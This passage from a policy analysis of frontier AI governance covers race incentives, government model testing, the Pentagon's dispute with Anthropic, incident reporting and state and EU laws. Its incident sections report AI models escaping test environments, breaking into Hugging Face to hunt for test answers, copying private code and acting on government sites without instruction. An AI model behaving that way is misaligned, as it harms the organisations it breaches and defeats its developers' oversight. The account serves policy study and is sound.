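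A review that delays every developer equally doesn't change the order in which they release their models. If developer A finishes a model 20 days before its rival B and both wait 30 days for a review, A still releases 20 days ahead. If only A waits, B releases 10 days before A. A developer that volunteers therefore risks being overtaken unless its rivals volunteer too, which is why the White House's pressure on Meta made sense.

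The reviews also have to take about the same time for each developer. If B finishes its model 20 days after A, but A's review takes 30 days and B's takes 5, B releases 5 days before A. The June order allows this because its 30-day limit is only a maximum. The export controls were even more unequal. They kept Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks while competitors kept selling models that, by Anthropic's account, could do the same things.

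A delay before release also does little to slow the part of the race that takes place inside companies, where developers use unreleased models to help build the next ones. Limiting employees' access during the review would slow that work somewhat. But a company that submits a model just before launch has probably been using it internally for some time.

Testing could also reduce race pressure by letting a government body assure each developer that its rivals are being careful. The American arrangements mostly fail to provide this assurance, because results go to officials and the developer concerned, and rivals cannot see the threshold or whether a particular model has crossed it. The tests also show more about what a model can do than about how carefully the company built it.

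Some of the information might even increase the pressure to race. NIST says one purpose of the agreements is a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition." If officials learn that a foreign competitor is close behind, they may encourage American companies to hurry. Likewise, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows it has a close rival takes larger risks.

Neither CAISI nor the framework can block a release, so a bad test result carries no formal penalty. But the government has other ways to punish a developer. The Commerce Department took Fable 5, a leading company's best product, off the market in an afternoon and, like the nuclear regulator at Peach Bottom, kept it off until the company had changed its safeguards. The case counts against David Victor's view, discussed in the previous section, that governments may no longer be able to threaten AI companies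 credibly.

The nuclear regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant because its operators were asleep on duty, a failure any utility could avoid. Anthropic, by contrast, had let government evaluators test its safeguards and still lost its product over a technique it considered harmless. A penalty makes developers more careful only if they can tell which precautions would avoid it. Otherwise they may put their effort into staying on good terms with officials.

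### The Pentagon's label on Anthropic

An older dispute shows how far the government may go when a developer refuses its terms. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

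On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department. The order did not apply to the rest of the government, and CAISI continued testing Anthropic's models.

The Pentagon argues that the military cannot rely on a tool whose supplier decides which lawful missions it will perform. It feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. Anthropic trains its restrictions into the model and could in theory change them through updates. Even if the Pentagon's argument is accepted, it leaves open why the department did not simply end the contract. Hegseth found that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

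Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On August 27, a federal court in California struck down the designation made under the first law, which requires an "adversary" bent on sabotage or subversion. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

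On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product. The majority reasoned that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulation, even if the motive is good. The case turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted over the contract and not over Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing restrictions the government dislikes. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* makes a similar point about ordinary software, since any supplier that can send out an update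 could count as a risk.

These events affect how safe a developer may feel in cooperating, though none of them was a dispute about testing. A company that hands over a model without safeguards is trusting a government that is also a customer and has punished a supplier for keeping restrictions. The June order calls for limits on how officials use and disclose what they receive. Anthropic has not withdrawn from testing, and it offered more access after the export controls than before. The offer may be sincere, since Anthropic had long favoured such tests, but a company hoping to get its main product back would have done the same.

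The label also affects race pressure. In the assurance game at the start, a developer with a careful rival got 3 by being careful and 2 by rushing. If the government took away business worth 1.5 from any developer that insisted on a precaution, being careful would bring only 1.5, and rushing would become the better choice. Anthropic seems to have been able to bear its loss. The appeals court noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller company might not be able to afford such a loss.

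Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration urged the court on November 18 to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

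## Reporting incidents and dangerous findings

Developers work with their models every day, while government testers see a new model for a limited time and look for particular dangers. Developers are therefore often the first to learn that a model has caused an accident or discovered something dangerous, and other people may find out only if the developer tells them.

### Why a developer might keep quiet

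A company that reports an accident takes on most of the risk, while much of the benefit goes to others. Its customers may leave, and lawyers may use the report against it. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents after the company disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Officials may also restrict a product, as they did with Fable 5. Criminals could learn a method from a detailed report, and rivals could find out what the company's unreleased models can do.

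Suppose, for illustration, that six developers each have one accident a year. A developer that reports its accident loses 3, and each of the other five gains 1 because it can then fix the same fault. If all six report, each gains 5 and loses 3, for a net gain of 2. If nobody reports, each gets 0. But a developer that stays silent while the others report gains 5, which discourages reporting and makes this another collective action problem.

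The six could agree to stop sharing reports with any developer they catch hiding an accident. A developer loses 5 if it is cut off and 3 if it reports an accident. The threat is therefore enough only if they catch more than 60 per cent of those who hide accidents, since 0.6 × 5 = 3. If the reports stayed within the group, so that customers and the press never saw them, and the loss from reporting fell to 0.5, catching just over 10 per cent would be enough.

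Protecting developers from blame also makes reporting less risky for them. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer protections for companies that share information responsibly. Such protection has to be limited, or a developer could escape responsibility for any accident by reporting it. A regulator could, for example, promise not to use a report as evidence if the developer files it promptly, but still punish whatever it can prove by other means.

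Who receives the report also matters. A good recipient can keep a secret, understands the problem well enough to act, and gains nothing from the sender's embarrassment. A direct competitor does gain from it, and a regulator may too if it wants to make an example of someone. Confidentiality also has drawbacks, as the nuclear industry's secret inspection ratings showed, and it should not stop a developer from immediately telling the people whose systems its model has damaged.

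### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers already have a limited circle of this kind. In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about the dangers of frontier AI. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In testimony to Congress, the Forum's executive director listed its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026).

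The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and later updates describe:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that others could exploit, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it, including information about who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting without human control.

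The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. Jailbreaks are good candidates for sharing because the same one often works on several companies' models, and a developer loses little by warning a rival. The list does not include release dates or training plans, which competitors would lose much more by sharing.

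The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement has no separate category for accidents, although an accident may reveal a flaw or a capability that the agreement covers. The Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority within a set period after something has gone wrong. Members may brief the government voluntarily, but the agreement is mainly between companies.

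The agreement's full text is not public. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The same contributor thought companies might approve the private sharing of safety research that they would be unwilling to publish. Some serious competitors, including xAI and all the Chinese developers, are outside the group.

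### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards because it expected them to stay inside an isolated test environment. The models reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face in search of answers to the test, and copied private code. They also broke into the systems of a customer of the technology company Modal Labs.

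| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By May 26 | An OpenAI team notices that models under test have reached the internet |
| July 11 to 13 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its own models |
| August 5 | Meta discloses one |
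| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

The July dates come from Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026). Once OpenAI had detected the activity, it disclosed it quickly, telling the victim after one day and the public after two. But it was slow to notice the intrusion, which was over and already known to the FBI by the time OpenAI found out, according to ARY News' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026).

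Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI's own team had seen models reach the internet by late May, 54 days before the company detected the July activity. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led to a faster response. An independent researcher later found that OpenAI's models had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May 13. OpenAI had already disclosed part of that activity, but other researchers who saw the evidence thought the probing went further than the company had described, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

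An escape that has not yet hurt anyone can warn developers before harm occurs, and other developers could have used the warning from this one. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement in July. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The earliest break-in was in April, and two of the victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, so if OpenAI shared what it saw in May, the warning does not seem to have prompted Anthropic to search.

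Meta learned of its case from Irregular, an outside company that runs its security tests and had helped Anthropic with its review. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. A configuration error had given the models internet access in both Meta's and Anthropic's tests, whereas OpenAI's models had got out of their test environment on their own. Fierce competitors may use the same contractor and have the same accident, which makes one company's report immediately useful to another. Irregular has promised to publish advice on running such tests safely.

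After its disclosure, OpenAI stopped testing models for two weeks and paused training of Astra, its next generation of models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. The company also extended its automatic monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that staff are supposed to pause any activity that triggers a serious warning if they cannot rule out a problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI slowed down partly because it had early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework.

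In September, OpenAI disclosed more cases, in which its models had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. On the Securities and Exchange Commission's site, for example, the models had found public information and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. The company warned the agencies involved, which found no leak of private information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). By then OpenAI had introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such events, but it acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

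Sam Altman gave one legitimate reason for withholding details. He wrote that when OpenAI's models find a flaw in another company's system, it is "their call to disclose or not" (Mint, *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents*). Publishing the flaw before its owner has repaired it would invite further attacks. A developer could still disclose that an accident had happened, what kind of model was involved and which precaution had failed.

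### Weaknesses in cryptography

A model can also discover something dangerous while doing what its developer asked. Cryptography protects bank transfers, messages and most other internet traffic by making them unreadable without a secret key. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve fast enough to break it, and in 2026 AI became much better at mathematics.

Anthropic's first discoveries in this area were fairly safe to publish. The company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

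In November the company was more careful with a set of papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new "post-quantum" standards meant to withstand quantum computers. It showed drafts to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing the main papers on November 30. The most prominent result was an attack that was faster in theory, but it needed a quantum computer and helped only against keys much larger than anyone uses.

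Rumours had spread in the meantime, and some people blamed the secrecy. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called it shameful that Anthropic and others had kept a harmless result quiet for weeks and caused needless panic. Mowshowitz replied in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that critics were blaming Anthropic for how others had covered the story. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) also blamed the commentators who had not waited for the disclosure. Both sides have a point, because a confidential review gives experts time to check a result, but once word gets out, the public knows only that something is wrong and may imagine the worst.

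The more serious findings were separate from these papers. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. VandeHei writes that this warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

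Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement saying that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They had then consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and unrelated to the post-quantum standards. They withheld the names of the affected systems, their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

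This caution makes sense because a mathematical weakness is harder to repair than a software bug. A programmer can often fix a bug in days, but every organisation that relies on the affected mathematical method has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own replacements several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Most other organisations have fewer engineers and less warning.

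### Should the research pause?

*The New York Times* reported that the NSA asked the two companies to suspend their cryptography research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) adds that the agency did not immediately respond to a request for comment. VandeHei also reports a request for a pause and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries".

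The companies took that argument from Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports care in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing the discoveries themselves. Nobody can assume that mathematics will stay within one country or a few companies. Cryptography is also strong because researchers have spent decades trying to break it, so a scheme that nobody has attacked deserves less trust. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest would agree that trying to break a scheme is valuable.

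Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. Intelligence officials worried instead that China might steal the work. Suppose a hostile state would need three years to find a weakness on its own, and defenders need two years to replace the affected systems. If American researchers find the weakness now and keep it secret, defenders finish a year before the state would find it. If the state steals the finding after six months, it has a year and a half to use it before defenders finish. Pausing would be better if theft were likely and independent discovery slow, while Goldwasser's position is stronger if theft is unlikely and discovery fast. Outsiders can't judge the risk of theft or the speed of discovery while the findings are secret.

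Goldwasser's argument also depends partly on openness, because much of the benefit comes from other experts checking the work and building on it. Research that only two companies and an intelligence agency can see brings less of that benefit. It can still give defenders an early warning, as it did in December.

The NSA, which receives these reports, also has mixed interests. It protects American networks but breaks other countries' codes, so it might want to leave a weakness unrepaired for its own use. In this case, however, it pressed for faster repairs. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, a developer that reports a dangerous capability to the NSA is telling an agency that may delay its next product.

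### What rivals should and should not learn

Reports of accidents and flaws tend to ease race pressure because they give each developer a reason to stop and check its own systems. Anthropic's search after the Hugging Face break-in is an example. Sharing defences also helps, because a developer that can copy a rival's safeguard can be careful without slowing down as much. Reports of failed attacks are useful too. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, formed by more than 20 cryptographers in November, urged AI companies to report which systems had resisted their models and how much effort had gone into trying to break them.

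News of how far ahead a rival is may have the opposite effect, as the models of racing showed. Real reports often contain both kinds of information. When OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in, it revealed that an unreleased model had carried out most of it. A competitor could take that as a reason to improve its test environments or to train a stronger model of its own. Every rival likewise learned from the joint statement that unreleased American models can find weaknesses in major cryptography. By withholding the dates, the companies at least made it harder to work out how large their lead was.

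One remedy is to send different information to different people. Rivals could learn which precaution failed and how to fix it, while a government body would also learn which model was involved and what it could do. This separation will sometimes fail, because a developer may need to know what a model did to defend against it. Developers that had agreed to slow down together would also need to know each other's capabilities to detect cheating. Without such an agreement, the case for keeping that information from competitors is stronger.

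### Channels for flaws and breaches

Several new channels are meant to move this information faster. The June executive order created one of them, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse led by the Treasury. If three companies' models find the same flaw in a widely used program, a clearinghouse can combine their reports, alert whoever maintains the program and keep the details private until a fix is ready. This reveals little about who is ahead, because the recipients don't need to know about the model that found the flaw.

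Anthropic runs a narrower channel, Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations use its Mythos models to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers have similar tools. These defenders can search their own systems without waiting for a report. But Anthropic both supplies the models and competes in the AI market, and organisations outside the project don't get the same head start.

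Neither approach can quickly fix a weakness in cryptography that thousands of organisations use. To deal with such a weakness, the government is bringing together AI developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the government has promised to give infrastructure operators the information they need to upgrade, but that its December 2 statement set no specific timetable.

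The White House task force's protocols for reporting breaches are meant for events like the one at Hugging Face. Their effect will depend largely on when the reporting deadline starts to run. OpenAI would have met a three-day deadline counted from when it detected the July activity, but not one counted from late May, when its team first saw models reach the internet. Protocols that cover only completed break-ins would therefore leave out the May observation, which was the most useful warning. Developers may also hesitate to report to the task force because its leader, Jay Clayton, oversees the NSA. And unless a law requires the report, a company can still decide that an event was too minor to mention.

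## Legal duties on frontier developers in California, New York and the European Union

California and the European Union now legally require frontier developers to do some of what they had previously only promised, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027.

A law can relieve race pressure because it applies to all competitors at once. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, a penalty of more than 1 for going fast made being careful the better choice for each developer, even if neither trusted the other. A law also binds companies that don't join voluntary schemes, such as xAI, which has stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum. How much the actual laws help depends on what they require, how large the penalties are and which developers they cover.

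### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in 2024 after the technology industry objected. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

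A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and responds to accidents. It must also explain how the company decides whether its safeguards are good enough to release a model or use it extensively in-house. With each new model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, which tests before release can miss.

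SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for models. A company must follow its own framework, but it may weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore permit both OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals and Anthropic's withdrawal of some unconditional promises. It also gives companies a reason to promise little, because each additional promise is another way to break the law.

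SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework. Rivals can therefore put more trust in a developer's published assurances, which is valuable in an assurance game.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It includes death or injury caused by theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

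Even the break-in at Hugging Face might not have met the definition. Nobody died, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, so lawyers would have had to argue about whether the models had deceived OpenAI. The escape that OpenAI's staff noticed in May would have been even harder to fit into the definition. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53, that California still has to ensure, among other things, that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

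California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers strong protection but covers few people. A developer may not silence or punish an employee who reports a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these rights belong only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53,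 but they may have less protection if they report a danger that breaks no rule.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, only large developers pay, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. If a company earns $50 billion a year and a new model adds 5 per cent to that, or about $6.8 million a day, the maximum fine for one violation equals about three and a half hours of the extra revenue. One rushed release could involve several violations, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but the fine alone is too small to change the payoffs of a close race.

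### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws have the same thresholds and definition of a critical incident, and they require developers to publish nearly identical material.

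New York's deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter, at 72 hours. Under the amendment as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), the 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot extend the deadline by delaying its own conclusion. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original bill set these at $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

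Large developers also have to register with the state, disclose their main owners and share the cost of the office that oversees them. This office, known as DIGIT, is part of the Department of Financial Services and can add reporting requirements without a new law. It could, for example, ask for more information after an incident. The RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers, although an early version did. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the omission a missed opportunity.

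New York is still setting up the offices and systems needed to carry out the RAISE Act. DIGIT's first full-time employee joined only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the state opened its registration portal and launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

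Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the same time and also requires independent audits. Legislators in California and New York considered outside assessments but dropped them.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act reaches further, covering general-purpose AI models offered in Europe wherever their providers are based. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. CSIS puts the threshold for these extra duties at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission's AI Office can also designate smaller models. Severe risks include large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, as well as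 weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The Act describes these duties only broadly, so independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted a voluntary Code of Practice to supply the details, with input from companies and civil society. Companies that sign it agree to have outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. The industry complained that this went beyond the Act, while Bengio argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". The Code sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits this list better than it fits the American definitions, although it is unclear how the duty applies to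 a model still in testing.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, so it does not have to devise and defend its own method. Meta has the same legal duties as the others. In this respect the Code is stronger than the pledges modelled by Han and colleagues, which left a developer that refused to sign free to race.

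The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and restrict the model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects such orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and to hurt companies more (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). That would fit the history of Peach Bottom and Fable 5, where the costly part was being unable to operate or sell.

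| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for the main safety duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, or designation |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
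| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle critical risks | No protection in the Act | Anonymous reporting tool and a separate EU directive |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Enforcement begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office gained its powers over these models on August 2, 2026, and first used them later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. The Office sent one set of formal questions about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included some of the most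 advanced developers. The Office sent a second set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. As of early December, no fine or order against a model seems to have followed.

Some Europeans want the AI Office to be bolder. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to a Chinese business news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Such pressure could make fines less of a deterrent if developers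 expect their own government to shield them.

California does not appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53 yet. In February, Wiener said it was too early to judge the law. From January 2027, state officials must publish yearly summaries of the incidents and whistleblower reports they have reviewed, without naming companies.

There seems to be no thorough study of compliance with any of these laws, and the closest evidence is about what companies did before the laws took effect. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found in 2025 that companies' published safety frameworks already matched much of the EU Code. It also cites the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. If both are right, the laws require little new from the most careful developers.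 They would mainly raise standards at less careful developers and make it harder for any developer to stop publishing when competition intensifies.

### The attempt to override state laws

The Trump administration wants a light national standard to replace the state laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025 but dropped it. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money, including broadband funding, from states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override such laws.

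An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts, Congress and how much a state needs federal funding. The order has not stopped states from legislating so far. Hochul first signed the RAISE Act about a week after it was issued, and Illinois enacted its law in mid-2026. KPMG (2026) warns that the state laws may still face legal challenges. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California can let developers meet the act's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule.

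The administration mainly argues that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. This argument has some merit, since developers could soon have to report the same incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. But a company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

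A federal law could reduce race pressure more than state laws do if it applied to the same companies and set heavier penalties. The pressure would grow if the federal government removed the state duties without replacing them. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI while telling the states to do the same (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

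### Three federal proposals

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026). The law would make the requirements that the state laws share into national rules and override state laws on the same risks. It would add yearly independent audits and require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before they are released. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Independent assessors would also measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their more capable successors with little human work.

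In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary with the same title as the plan, Khan (2026) worries mainly that Congress can override state laws in a day, while CAISI would need years to develop the evaluation methods. Developers might therefore spend a long time with neither set of rules in force. The plan also leaves "severe risk" undefined, and there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. Because of the deadline, the strength of the testing duty depends on CAISI's staffing. If CAISI could finish 20 evaluations a year on time and developers released 30 covered models, a third of them could reach the public without a completed test.

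Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would give the government more power. They released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June and introduced the Frontier Act on July 23. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the Frontier Act would require audits and assessments that depend on a developer's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce could license private organisations to do the assessments. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

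Under the Accord, each company picks its own auditor. Licensing addresses this weakness because the government could withdraw the licence of an assessor that was too lenient. Khan questions whether private assessors are needed when there are only about five frontier developers, and thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent. The power to suspend development would change developers' incentives more than any fine in the state laws. But the threshold for using it is high, and officials might recognise an imminent catastrophe too late. If they suspended one company for a fault that its rivals shared, as Anthropic and Meta shared a configuration error, the rivals would gain ground while running the same risk.

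Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the narrower AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the Frontier Act. It would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of suspending them or shutting them down, including by cutting off users. A similar requirement was one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, and CSIS notes that the later state laws left it out. A working off switch could limit the damage from a model that escapes. It would do little to reduce race pressure, because a company that stopped its model would still fall behind its competitors. A developer also could not easily recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

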